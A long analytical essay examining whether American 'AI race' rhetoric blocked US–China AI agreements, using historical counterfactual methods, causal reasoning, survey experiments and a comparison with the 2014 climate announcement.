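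According to *Causality and Association* (2007), case law from some American courts suggests that a plaintiff can show that an exposure probably caused an illness if it more than doubled the risk in the plaintiff's population. In the example, race framing raised the failure rate from 60% to 90%, a factor of only 1.5. The blocking claim would fail by this rule of thumb, even though the framing caused 30 additional failures across the 100 pairs.

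The record fills only one cell of the table, because there is only one pair of countries, and it had race framing and no deep agreement. The bottom row is empty. On that evidence, PN could be anything from 0 to 1, so any specific figure is an opinion, though it may be a well-informed one.

Better general knowledge about rhetoric and diplomacy would be of limited help in judging what would have happened without threat narratives. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) separates questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. If Ann has a headache and wonders whether to take an aspirin, clinical trials give her a fairly direct answer. If she took one, feels better and wonders whether the aspirin is the reason, the trials bear on her question only indirectly, since the headache might have gone away anyway. Similarly, evidence that calm language helps negotiations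 in general would be a good reason to use it at the next round of AI talks, but it wouldn't show that harsh language made the last round fail.

It can also be uncertain whether the cause was present. When it is unclear whether a patient was exposed to a drug, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability of exposure. Americans talked about an AI race in public, but it is less clear that the officials who ran the talks thought in those terms. If PN were 40%, and the chance that race framing guided those officials were 80%, the probability that it blocked an agreement would be 32%.

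Race framing could have been harmful even if its PN were low. Suppose that chip controls and race framing were each enough to prevent a deep agreement. Removing only one would then change nothing, so PN would be zero for both. Tian and Pearl have a separate measure, the probability of sufficiency, for the chance that a cause would have produced the outcome in a case where neither the cause nor the outcome was present. Critics of race framing need to show necessity, because they say that agreements would have followed without the framing.

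### Tests for an imagined history

There is no second US–China relationship to compare, so the argument depends on how good the imagined history is. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin wrote the first systematic rules for judging historical counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) revised their list and added tests other scholars had since proposed.

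To make a counterfactual clear enough to judge, the analyst must state the antecedent (the fact that changes), the consequent (the result) and the path from one to the other. Levy's example is the claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914. The claim doesn't specify how he survived, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted very differently to no attack than to a shot that missed him and killed his wife. It also matters whether "no war" means no world war or no local war with Serbia, and for how long. But each added detail makes the story less likely, so Levy recommends a moderate amount. "Relations would have gone better with less hostility" is too vague to judge. A claim with about the right amount of detail is "without race talk from the White House after Woodside, Beijing would have held a second round by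 the end of 2024."

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the antecedent should also change as little of the real history as possible. Levy likes the example of Al Gore winning the 2000 American presidential election, which would have taken only a few more valid ballots in Florida. Changes to a country's culture or political system meet this standard much less well, because they take decades and would have altered many other things along the way. Levy also excludes options that leaders passed over because they feared a political backlash at home, even if those options were formally open to them. By this rule, removing Washington's fear of China is an enormous change compared with cutting a line about winning the race from one speech.

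Historians usually want to know how the imagined change could have come about. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* describes how Yuen Foong Khong studied the claim that Britain should have confronted Hitler at Munich in 1938. Neville Chamberlain was too sure of his policy of appeasement, so Khong looked for a different prime minister and found three known hawks who could plausibly have had the job: Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill. The philosopher David Lewis instead let the change happen by a sort of small miracle, without explaining its origins.

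Next, the changed fact must be compatible with everything else the story keeps. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this cotenability, and many counterfactuals fail this test. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow gives the example of Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election to John F. Kennedy. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, so it seems reasonable that as president he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, Cuba would not have had a communist government to accept Soviet missiles.

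A dispute about 1914 is even closer to the blocking claim, because it is about a belief. Stephen Van Evera argued that a "cult of the offensive", the conviction that whoever attacked first would have a huge advantage, was a major cause of the First World War. Without it, he thought, governments could have waited longer before mobilising and corrected their mistakes, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that the great powers had adopted offensive plans to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, they could not have made credible threats on their allies' behalf, and that might have led to different wars. Fearon reads Sagan as arguing that one can't remove the cult and leave the rest of 1914 as it was. Realists could similarly object that if race framing reflects a real strategic problem, leaders who didn't see AI as a race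 would still have had to handle that problem, and their approach might have been no better for the talks.

Fearon adds that critics cannot reject such a claim just by saying that the supposed change "could not have happened". They have to show that the change would also have altered something else that affects the outcome. He expects claims about specific decisions to pass this test more easily than claims about big causes such as nationalism.

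The claim also needs a generalisation that links the changed fact to the result. "If someone had struck that match, it would have lit" is convincing because people know about friction, sulphur and oxygen, and can check that the match was dry. Goodman called such generalisations connecting principles. Levy admits that very few in international relations deserve to be called laws, so he accepts more limited ones if they can be tested somewhere in the real world. The blocking claim needs a principle such as "leaders concede more to a rival when doing so does them less political harm at home", and the evidence for it has to come from negotiations other than the ones it is meant to explain.

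A claim about what would have happened otherwise is more likely to be right if it depends on fewer steps. Lebow imagined that Mozart had lived to 65 and that his later music had held back Romanticism, with political effects that eventually spared Europe the First World War and the Holocaust. He counted at least five steps in this story. Even if each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. For the same reason, the claim that kinder words in early 2024 would have improved the Geneva meeting that May is much easier to defend than the claim that they would have produced a treaty by 2026.

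Later events can also bring history back to its original course after a change. Levy calls these events redirecting counterfactuals. After the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965, the United States escalated the war in Vietnam, and some people later treated the attack as an important cause. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed. "Pleikus are like streetcars", he said, meaning that if this attack had not happened, another soon would have.

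Strategic behaviour makes this more likely, because people who dislike where events are heading will try to change them. Lebow argued that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a more defensive plan by 1917, and the danger of a great war would have passed. Levy replied that German leaders could also foresee this and would have had a strong reason to fight before it happened. Similarly, if the White House had dropped talk of an AI race in 2023, companies that benefited from it would still have had a reason to revive it in 2024.

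Finally, a counterfactual has to be more plausible than the alternatives. Frank Harvey, for example, challenged the common assumption that a President Gore would not have invaded Iraq in 2003. He studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war as well. Other scholars dispute his conclusion, but he improved the debate by drawing attention to Gore's likely advisers, whom few people had thought relevant to explaining Bush's decision. The case also illustrates that a small, easily imagined change in the past need not change the outcome.

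Fearon's method for comparing two suspected causes is to imagine each one without the other. For the AI talks, that means imagining one history with the chip controls but no race framing, and another with race framing but no chip controls. If Beijing seems much more likely to have accepted limits on AI in the second history, the controls mattered more than the framing.

Levy wants analysts to combine this kind of reasoning with comparisons between cases and with process tracing, rather than rely on it alone. Process tracing means following the documents and testimony step by step from a supposed cause to its effect.

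### Are the tests too strict?

In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), Lebow thinks some of these tests would rule out most useful counterfactuals. He objects in particular to a rule from Fearon's later work, which allows only counterfactuals whose causes are close to their effects and change little else. A change big enough to test a theory will nearly always change several things at once. He quotes the political scientist Steven Weber, who complained that such rules reward people for varying the factors they already understand. Knowing that a change is minimal requires knowing a great deal about how the factors affect one another, and someone who knew that much would hardly need the counterfactual.

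He is also unimpressed by the demand for well-established theory, because he thinks international relations has none. The most believable small changes, such as a missed shot or a wrong turn, come from outside any political theory. The theories are mostly about big things like the balance of power, which nobody can alter with a small change.

Mahoney and Barrenechea (2019), in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, found a similar tension through logical analysis. The minimal-rewrite rule tends to favour small, chance events, and the counterfactuals that matter most are often not the most plausible. This is a problem for the blocking claim because race framing is a habit of thought shared by many people over several years. Removing all of it is a large change, while removing one speech may be too small a change to make any difference.

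Levy's version of the tests partly accommodates Lebow's views. Levy doesn't insist on statistical laws and accepts other kinds of evidence, and he points out that small events such as an assassination or a close election can have very large consequences. Lebow's eight criteria overlap heavily with Levy's. Lebow says they can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot prove good ones, and he mostly values counterfactuals for opening people's minds to other possibilities. That is a fair use, but people who say that race framing blocked agreements are offering an explanation, and often asking for a policy change because of it, so they need to meet the stricter standard. Lebow himself accepts that validation matters when the aim is to test a proposition.

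### Convenience and hindsight

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, partly because people tend to choose the ones that suit them. Levy warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support an interpretation or a policy they already favour. In an early example, the Roman historian Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome. Some scholars suspect that Livy was really making a point about Roman politics.

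After the Cuban missile crisis, many American officials and scholars said that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would never have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been tougher in earlier confrontations. Lebow says they had no evidence for this, but it became the conventional wisdom, and he thinks it contributed to later decisions, including the American intervention in Vietnam. But evidence that came out of the Soviet Union in the Gorbachev era suggests that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop them.

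For a quarter of a century, Americans explained a Soviet decision with a story that made one side of an American argument look good. The same could easily happen with AI. Critics of the technology companies have a motive to believe that the companies' rhetoric ruined a good chance of agreement, while officials who supported the chip controls have a motive to believe there was never any chance. Beijing's records are closed, so neither group has had to face the kind of evidence that undermined the story about Cuba.

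Analysts also have to deal with hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to think the outcome was always likely, and they forget how unsure they once were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments in the 1970s. Hardly any experts expected the end of the Cold War, but many later described it as more or less inevitable. Similarly, anyone who knows that the Geneva talks had no second round will be tempted to see signs of failure in the first.

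Thinking through alternatives can correct this bias or overcorrect it. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group received only the question, a second also received a list of three moments when events might have gone another way, and a third received that list with arguments for why each turn was plausible. The more help the experts had in imagining alternatives, the less inevitable the real outcome seemed.

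The experts' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Tetlock and Lebow asked them when a peaceful ending had become inevitable, and also when all the more violent endings had become impossible. These questions are logically the same, but the experts saw more room for chance when asked the second. A vivid account of the AI deal that might have been will therefore make that deal seem more likely, even if it contains no new facts.

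### An attempt to put numbers on the US–China relationship

In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) describe a pilot project that tried to bring more rigour to arguments about where American policy towards China had gone wrong. They interviewed 15 experts and read the work of many others. They sorted American opinion into four schools of thought, according to how aggressive their members think China's intentions are and how strong they think its capabilities are. They summarised each school in an 800-word essay, then cut each essay to 80 words.

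Next they turned these views into probabilities. They estimated, for example, that the school most worried about China was 80% confident that the country is "more aggressive", and that the least worried school put this at 30%. They also estimated how likely each school would consider five possible futures:

- China lashes out militarily within ten years.
- China opens a huge technological lead over the United States.
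- China's military becomes as strong as America's.
- China runs into unexpected economic trouble.
- The two countries cooperate on shared interests.

Each of the four schools had a forecast for each of the five futures, making 20 in all. The team then built four alternative histories from events that the experts had raised. In these, the United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences, took a harder line in the dispute over Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each history, the team worked out how much every school would revise its view of China and how its forecasts would change. This produced 80 new forecasts to compare with the original 20.

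Most of the forecasts hardly changed. Supposing that Taiwan had prepared better lowered the most worried school's forecast that China would lash out from 39% to 32%. Supposing that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had not happened lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan by only three points. No future outcome went from likely to unlikely. The researchers suggest that many supposed turning points in the relationship were "red herring hinges", events that experts argue about a great deal but that changed very little.

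The effect is small partly because of the arithmetic. The project used a Bayesian net, a model in which changing one belief changes others according to fixed probabilities. In a much simpler version with invented numbers, suppose a school is 80% sure that China is aggressive, and puts the chance of an attack at 45% if it is and 15% if it isn't. Its overall forecast is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 39%. If a different past would have cut its confidence from 80% to 60%, a large change, the forecast would still fall only to 33%, because the school was never certain that an aggressive China would attack or that a less aggressive one wouldn't.

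More basically, none of these figures measures what would have happened. Scoblic and his co-authors estimated the experts' probabilities from what the experts had said and written, then estimated how the experts would have revised them. The 39% and the 32% are therefore guesses about opinions, and even a perfect version of the exercise would show only what American analysts believe about alternative histories. Scoblic and his co-authors say they are settling for a "silver" standard because nobody has a gold one, and they accept that they may have misread the experts or picked the wrong events.

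Still, the exercise helps somewhat in judging the blocking claim. People have to state how much they think a different past would have mattered, which is harder to leave vague than a general feeling that things could have gone better. The exercise also gives a mild reason to doubt that any single American decision would have transformed the relationship. But none of the four altered pasts involved a change in rhetoric, and none of the five futures was an agreement on AI. The four schools were also all American, so the pilot doesn't show how officials in Beijing would have responded to a different American policy.

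## Could the race framing have been absent, and would that have changed the governments' choices?

The blocking claim is about a past that differs from the real one only in that Americans did not describe AI as a race against China. How big a change that is depends on how many people described AI that way, and for how long, before the two governments began to talk.

### How race framing took hold in Washington

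American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer describes how quickly others took up the theme. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in a sponsored magazine article that the country faced a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

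The race framing gained an official proponent in 2018, when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission published its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* criticized the government for not "organizing or investing to win the technology competition against a committed competitor". The commission wanted a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

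In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces much of the work on the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at Geneva less than two years later. ChatGPT came out the month after the controls. From then on, worry about AGI spread through the administration, as did the idea that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

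The AI companies changed their message at about the same time. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that over two years the leading laboratories had moved from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about what would happen if China got there first. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing used money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to run a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that members of Congress who wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws said America would otherwise lose the race. In July 2025 the White House titled its own AI plan "Winning the Race".

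Much of this history comes from critics of race framing, who look for commercial motives, and some of the people they describe were surely sincere. Their sincerity matters less to the blocking claim than how many of them there were. By the time of the Geneva talks, social media companies, defence contractors, AI laboratories, a congressional commission and officials of two administrations had all used some version of the race framing, so no single decision could have removed it.

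Removing the American race framing would also have left Chinese talk of competition in place. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that China's AI+ framework calls the technology "a new focus of international competition". However, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* finds fewer calls to race or counter the other side in Chinese documents than in American ones, and suggests that this reflects a mixture of conviction and diplomatic strategy.

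### Three ways to change the past

When the commission wrote its 2021 report, the idea of presenting AI mainly as a hazard shared by the United States and China was already available. Pascal and Hwang (2019) had argued for a mix of competition and cooperation in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. According to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, part of the commission's job was to study the risks of military AI, including escalation. Its report even contained a shared-risk proposal, which urged the government to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to "seek similar commitments from Russia and China". Biden and Xi endorsed much the same principle in Lima more than three years later.

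For the commissioners to avoid the race framing, much more than their emphasis would have had to change. Congress had created the commission to serve national security, and industry insiders filled many of its seats. Race framing also probably explains much of the report's influence. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that anyone who attaches the word China to a proposal can get it done. A report about a shared hazard, published before ChatGPT, might have attracted as little notice as most commission reports do. The counterfactual therefore has trouble with the cotenability test, because it keeps the commission's influence while removing much of what probably produced it.

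*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 members of the public. Existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, behind jobs and children. Chatbots were already widely known by then, so commissioners trying to alarm Congress about existential risk in 2021 would probably have found it even harder.

The companies would also have kept warning about China. Zuckerberg and Altman were doing so before the commission started writing, so a different report would have removed only one of many sources of these warnings. The actual report contained both the race framing and the nuclear proposal, so the two were compatible in at least one document.

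Removing the race framing from the chip controls would have required a smaller change. The Biden administration could have adopted the same rules in October 2022 without any talk of supremacy in AI. It had other reasons, some of which the Commerce Department gave at the time, such as China's weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own people. Officials would have had to drop a few lines, such as Sullivan's statement in a speech three weeks before the rules that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

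China would have lost the chips even without the race framing. According to American participants, the Chinese delegation at Geneva turned quickly to the export controls. *MAD problem*, an unsigned article of uncertain origin, reports that the delegation refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted them. A politer explanation of the controls would probably not have satisfied a government that wanted the chips. Xi did also object to the motive, telling Biden at Woodside that the controls were an attempt to contain China's development. But he could have drawn that conclusion from the rules alone, since they covered the whole country and applied to chips with many civilian uses.

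One could also imagine a larger change, in which American officials never believed a lead in AI was so important. Private remarks to Axios, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, suggest that the officials' public language, if anything, understated this belief. Without it, they would probably have written narrower chip controls, or none. Both the controls and the framing would then have been different, so if Beijing had been more cooperative, nobody could tell which difference was the cause.

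The claim that race rhetoric blocked agreements is hard to defend. Dropping the rhetoric alone is a small change that would probably have achieved little. If the governments had not believed they were in a race, that might have achieved a lot, but it would also have changed their policies, and the claim would no longer be about rhetoric.

The smallest change would be for Sullivan and Wang to have set a date in autumn 2024 for the second round of AI talks they had agreed to in August. Officials arrange such meetings all the time, and very little else in the history would have to be different.

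However, this rewrite changes the outcome but not the framing. If a second round had gone ahead amid the race talk, it would count slightly against the blocking claim. To test the claim this way, someone has to identify which race talk stopped the meeting. Candidates include Aschenbrenner's essays, published three weeks after Geneva, and Altman's warning that same summer, quoted by Werner, that a Chinese lead in AI would let Beijing force foreign companies to hand over user data. But neither man worked for the government, and Sullivan does not blame such talk for the delay in his later accounts.

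It is also unclear what a second round would have achieved. The delegations would have faced the same two problems as in May: the chip controls and a danger that the Chinese considered remote. After the election on 5 November, Beijing would also have been negotiating with people who were about to leave office. Regular meetings might have made the dialogue harder for Trump's officials to drop, but they didn't continue it even though Sullivan urged them to. The two presidents also agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons without a second round.

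This counterfactual gives some support to the partial version of the claim. Both governments had already accepted the idea of another meeting, so a slightly better atmosphere might have prevented the delay in holding it, though that delay is a much smaller loss than the loss of a deep agreement.

### Rivalry as a common cause

All three rewrites face the same difficulty, because the rivalry between the two countries may have produced both the race talk and the failure to agree. A simple causal diagram illustrates this possibility, with each arrow meaning "helps to cause".

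- Rivalry → race framing
- Rivalry → no deep agreement
- Race framing → no deep agreement

Hardly anyone disputes the first two arrows, and the claim that race talk blocked agreements is about the third. If only the first two existed, race talk and failed negotiations would still appear together, but removing the talk would not change the outcome of the negotiations.

Race framing may in turn make the rivalry worse. Werner describes a loop in which Western talk of a winner-takes-all contest pushes China to accelerate, which then seems to justify the talk. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing likewise thinks the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship.

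In a causal diagram with dates, the rivalry of 2021 contributes to the race framing of 2022 and 2023, which contributes to the rivalry of 2024. The earlier rivalry is a confounder, so an analyst who ignores it will exaggerate the effect of the framing. The later rivalry is partly a result of the framing and one way the framing could have prevented an agreement, so an analyst who holds it constant will miss part of the framing's effect. The same applies to any part of the chip controls that race framing produced.

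There is some evidence that shifts in power reduce the appetite for cooperation. Nguyen and two co-authors ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China on how a possible change in the balance of power affects attitudes to freer trade between the two. The results supported their expectation that people in the rising country would be keener on cooperation than people in the declining one. In an earlier version, Schweinberger (2022) attributed this to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains. However, a survey can only describe a change in power to people, and describing a rival as rising is itself a kind of framing. So these experiments support the second arrow without fully separating it from the third.

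Three alternative explanations make somewhat different predictions about a world with the same rivalry but no race talk. If congressional hostility to China was the obstacle, presidents could still have reached informal understandings like Lima, which needed no vote, but a treaty would have failed in the Senate. If the chip controls themselves were the obstacle, Beijing would have refused to discuss limits on AI for as long as the controls lasted, whatever Washington's rhetoric. If verification was the obstacle, the two governments could have signed thin agreements but not deep ones, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, states may not limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Some Americans lack that trust, and National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States would obey any rules while the Chinese Communist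 Party would make sure that China did not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development by the two powers, and in its main example voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Rhetoric would matter in such a model only if it changed the cost of monitoring or what each side stood to gain. All three explanations predict no deep agreement by the end of 2025, so the actual absence of one cannot distinguish them from each other or from the blocking claim.

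### Does framing change willingness to cooperate?

The blocking claim also depends on an assumption, roughly that hearing about a race makes people less willing to cooperate with their rival. Researchers can test this by experiment, which they can't do with the history of the Geneva talks.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did so in 2018, well before ChatGPT, and published the results the next year in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They surveyed 2,000 Americans, all of whom first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in autonomous weapons, surveillance and the like. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read a short news article:

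- A nationalist article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article about risk argued that the arms race could increase the danger of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

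Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, with a correlation of only −0.05. The articles made little difference, except for the one about risk, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, as the study measured it. According to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, the correlation among people given that article was −0.12, which suggests they were slightly more inclined to see the two policies as alternatives.

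The experiment's results count against the connecting principle. A nationalist article about staying ahead of China did not make Americans less willing to cooperate with it, and an appeal to common humanity did not make them more willing. But the experiment is a flawed test of the blocking claim because everyone, including the control group, had already read about an arms race. It compared several versions of the race story, so it can't show how people would answer if nobody had mentioned a race.

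In the same survey, people put the chance that the two countries would cooperate at 48% for making AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. Americans in 2018 evidently did not think the rivalry ruled out cooperation.

Newer experiments include Chinese respondents but ask slightly different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The policies differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

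Across all seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, a gap about four times as large as for the other two features. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom also preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where opinions reflect a country's competitive position. If they are right, the rivalry affects opinion directly, and calmer speeches would not remove that effect.

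They also found that people who thought AI was riskier cared more about safety. Support for international rules was instead associated with a general belief in solving global problems together, even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Warnings about AI might therefore increase demand for safety without increasing demand for rules that a rival has helped to write, in which case shared-risk framing might not have led to agreements.

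A rival's involvement seems to reduce support for a technology. In a pilot with 199 Americans, Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked whether the government should encourage or restrict the use of a technology, and varied where it came from. Average support for advanced technology was 3.5 if it was domestic, 2.9 if it came from a friendly country and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. They also plan to survey a Chinese sample. But refusing to use a rival's product is different from refusing to sign an agreement with the rival, and someone who dislikes Chinese chatbots might want rules for Chinese laboratories even more as a result.

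Fear of China led some Americans to support a deal. When the research firm Engagious tested messages in August 2026, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated its own AI, nothing would make China do the same. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot with 42 members of one Telegram channel, hints at a similar effect. Participants who first imagined being an American president who had just learned of a Chinese AI breakthrough gave higher estimates of the chances of cooperation. The sample is too small and narrow to prove much, and the question was about what participants expected, not what they wanted. Still, the connecting principle assumes that threats push people away from agreements, and the Cold War raises the possibility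 that a frightening enough threat does the opposite.

*The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) provides the best evidence about people close to power. In December 2022, two months after the chip controls, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign policy experts, including 255 policymakers who had served under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Trump in his first term. Respondents rated the threat from China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad, on a scale from 0 to 6. Policymakers rated it between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than academics, think tank researchers and the public did.

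Lin and Ralston then tested whether different Chinese messages would reassure anyone. All respondents read that Foreign Minister Wang Yi considered worries about the programme overblown, and some also read a randomly assigned reason. When Wang pointed to China's steps to forgive or restructure African debts, think tank researchers felt half a point less threatened. An appeal to mutual gains had a similar effect on Republican experts and on specialists in security and East Asia. None of the messages reassured policymakers, and an appeal to fairness, that China was only doing what America did, made both them and the public feel slightly more threatened.

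So framing can change specialists' minds, sometimes by a respectable amount, which gives some support to the connecting principle. But policymakers are the more relevant group, and among them Lin and Ralston found only a change for the worse. Policymakers may know more and be harder to fool, or years of talk about the Chinese threat may have closed their minds. Critics of race framing will prefer the second explanation, but the experiment doesn't show which is right. It also tested Chinese messages about ports and debts, whereas the blocking claim concerns American messages about AI.

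### What officials mean by safety

Calmer language would have helped less if the two governments meant different things by the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that this is a large part of the problem. They collected official AI policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order on AI, the European AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They mapped which terms appeared together within stretches of 15 words.

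To find the company that "safety" keeps, they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of stretches that contain the first term, P(y) the share that contain the second, and P(x, y) the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. If each term occurs in 10% of stretches and both occur in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

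| | Closest companion of "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the American documents treat safety mainly as an engineering matter of whether a system works reliably. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and they connect it with social order and control over what AI systems produce. They think that coordination fails because governments have no common subject to coordinate on, and that goodwill alone would not fix this.

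This would help to explain why American worries about runaway AI seemed academic to the Chinese at Geneva. It also counts against the blocking claim, since the mismatch would remain even if nobody talked about a race. But the evidence is too thin to fully support the conclusion. The word "safety" appears only 26 times in the American documents, and "finance", one of the most influential terms in the American network by Guo and Zhang's measure, appears six times. The most common American term they list is "automated system", and the prominence of education, employment and discrimination suggests that the documents are mostly about protecting Americans at home. A study of domestic regulation is weak evidence of what American diplomats tell Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts set out an ideal and may differ from what officials do. Biden and Xi were also able to agree on a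 sentence about nuclear weapons despite the different meanings.

### The distance between opinion and decisions

Opinion polls have the same limitation, and their results also depend on the question asked. In October 2025, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* described public opinion as in step with the White House's race framing, at least for now. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less agreement, with 43% considering it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Answers change when pollsters mention a tradeoff. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters, if they had to choose, would prefer stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular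 than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists' groups that want AI rules.

So if voters had been setting policy, race framing would have influenced it less than the speeches suggest. The framing may have worked mainly on officials and members of Congress, who hear far more of it and may also have started it. None of the experiments described here included the people who negotiated at Geneva or Lima, and negotiators weigh things that a survey cannot reproduce, such as what their intelligence agencies tell them and what they hope to get in exchange.

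Public opinion and government policy don't match in China either. Chinese respondents told Lundgren and Tallberg that they preferred national rules, while their government was calling for the United Nations to lead on governing AI. In the United States, The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) describes a June 2025 poll by the Committee of 100, a civic group, in which most Americans favoured cooperation with China. The Trump administration let the AI dialogue lapse that same year.

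## What made the 2014 US–China climate announcement possible?

On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced targets for their countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) calls climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity", a clear case of shared-risk framing. If rivals agree more easily when they fear the same thing instead of each other, the effect should be visible here. The agreement also left an unusually full record, including negotiators' accounts of what happened in the talks, which surveys can't show.

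### From Copenhagen to Beijing

The two countries had been opponents on climate for years. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for developed countries, which exempted China, and it never had a chance of ratification in the US Senate. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, first met his Chinese counterpart in March 2009. This was Xie Zhenhua, vice-chairman of China's main economic planning body. In Georgetown University's podcast interview *Todd Stern* (2019), Stern recalls suggesting at that meeting that climate could become a "positive pillar" in a relationship full of quarrels over currency, human rights and the South China Sea.

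That December, governments met in Copenhagen to agree on a successor to Kyoto, and the meeting nearly collapsed. The United States would not accept legally binding targets unless China did, and China refused. China also would not let outsiders review its emissions reports. On the last day, Obama walked uninvited into a room where Premier Wen Jiabao was meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Within about an hour, they agreed on "international consultations and analysis" of each country's reports. But the full conference would not adopt the resulting accord and instead took note of it.

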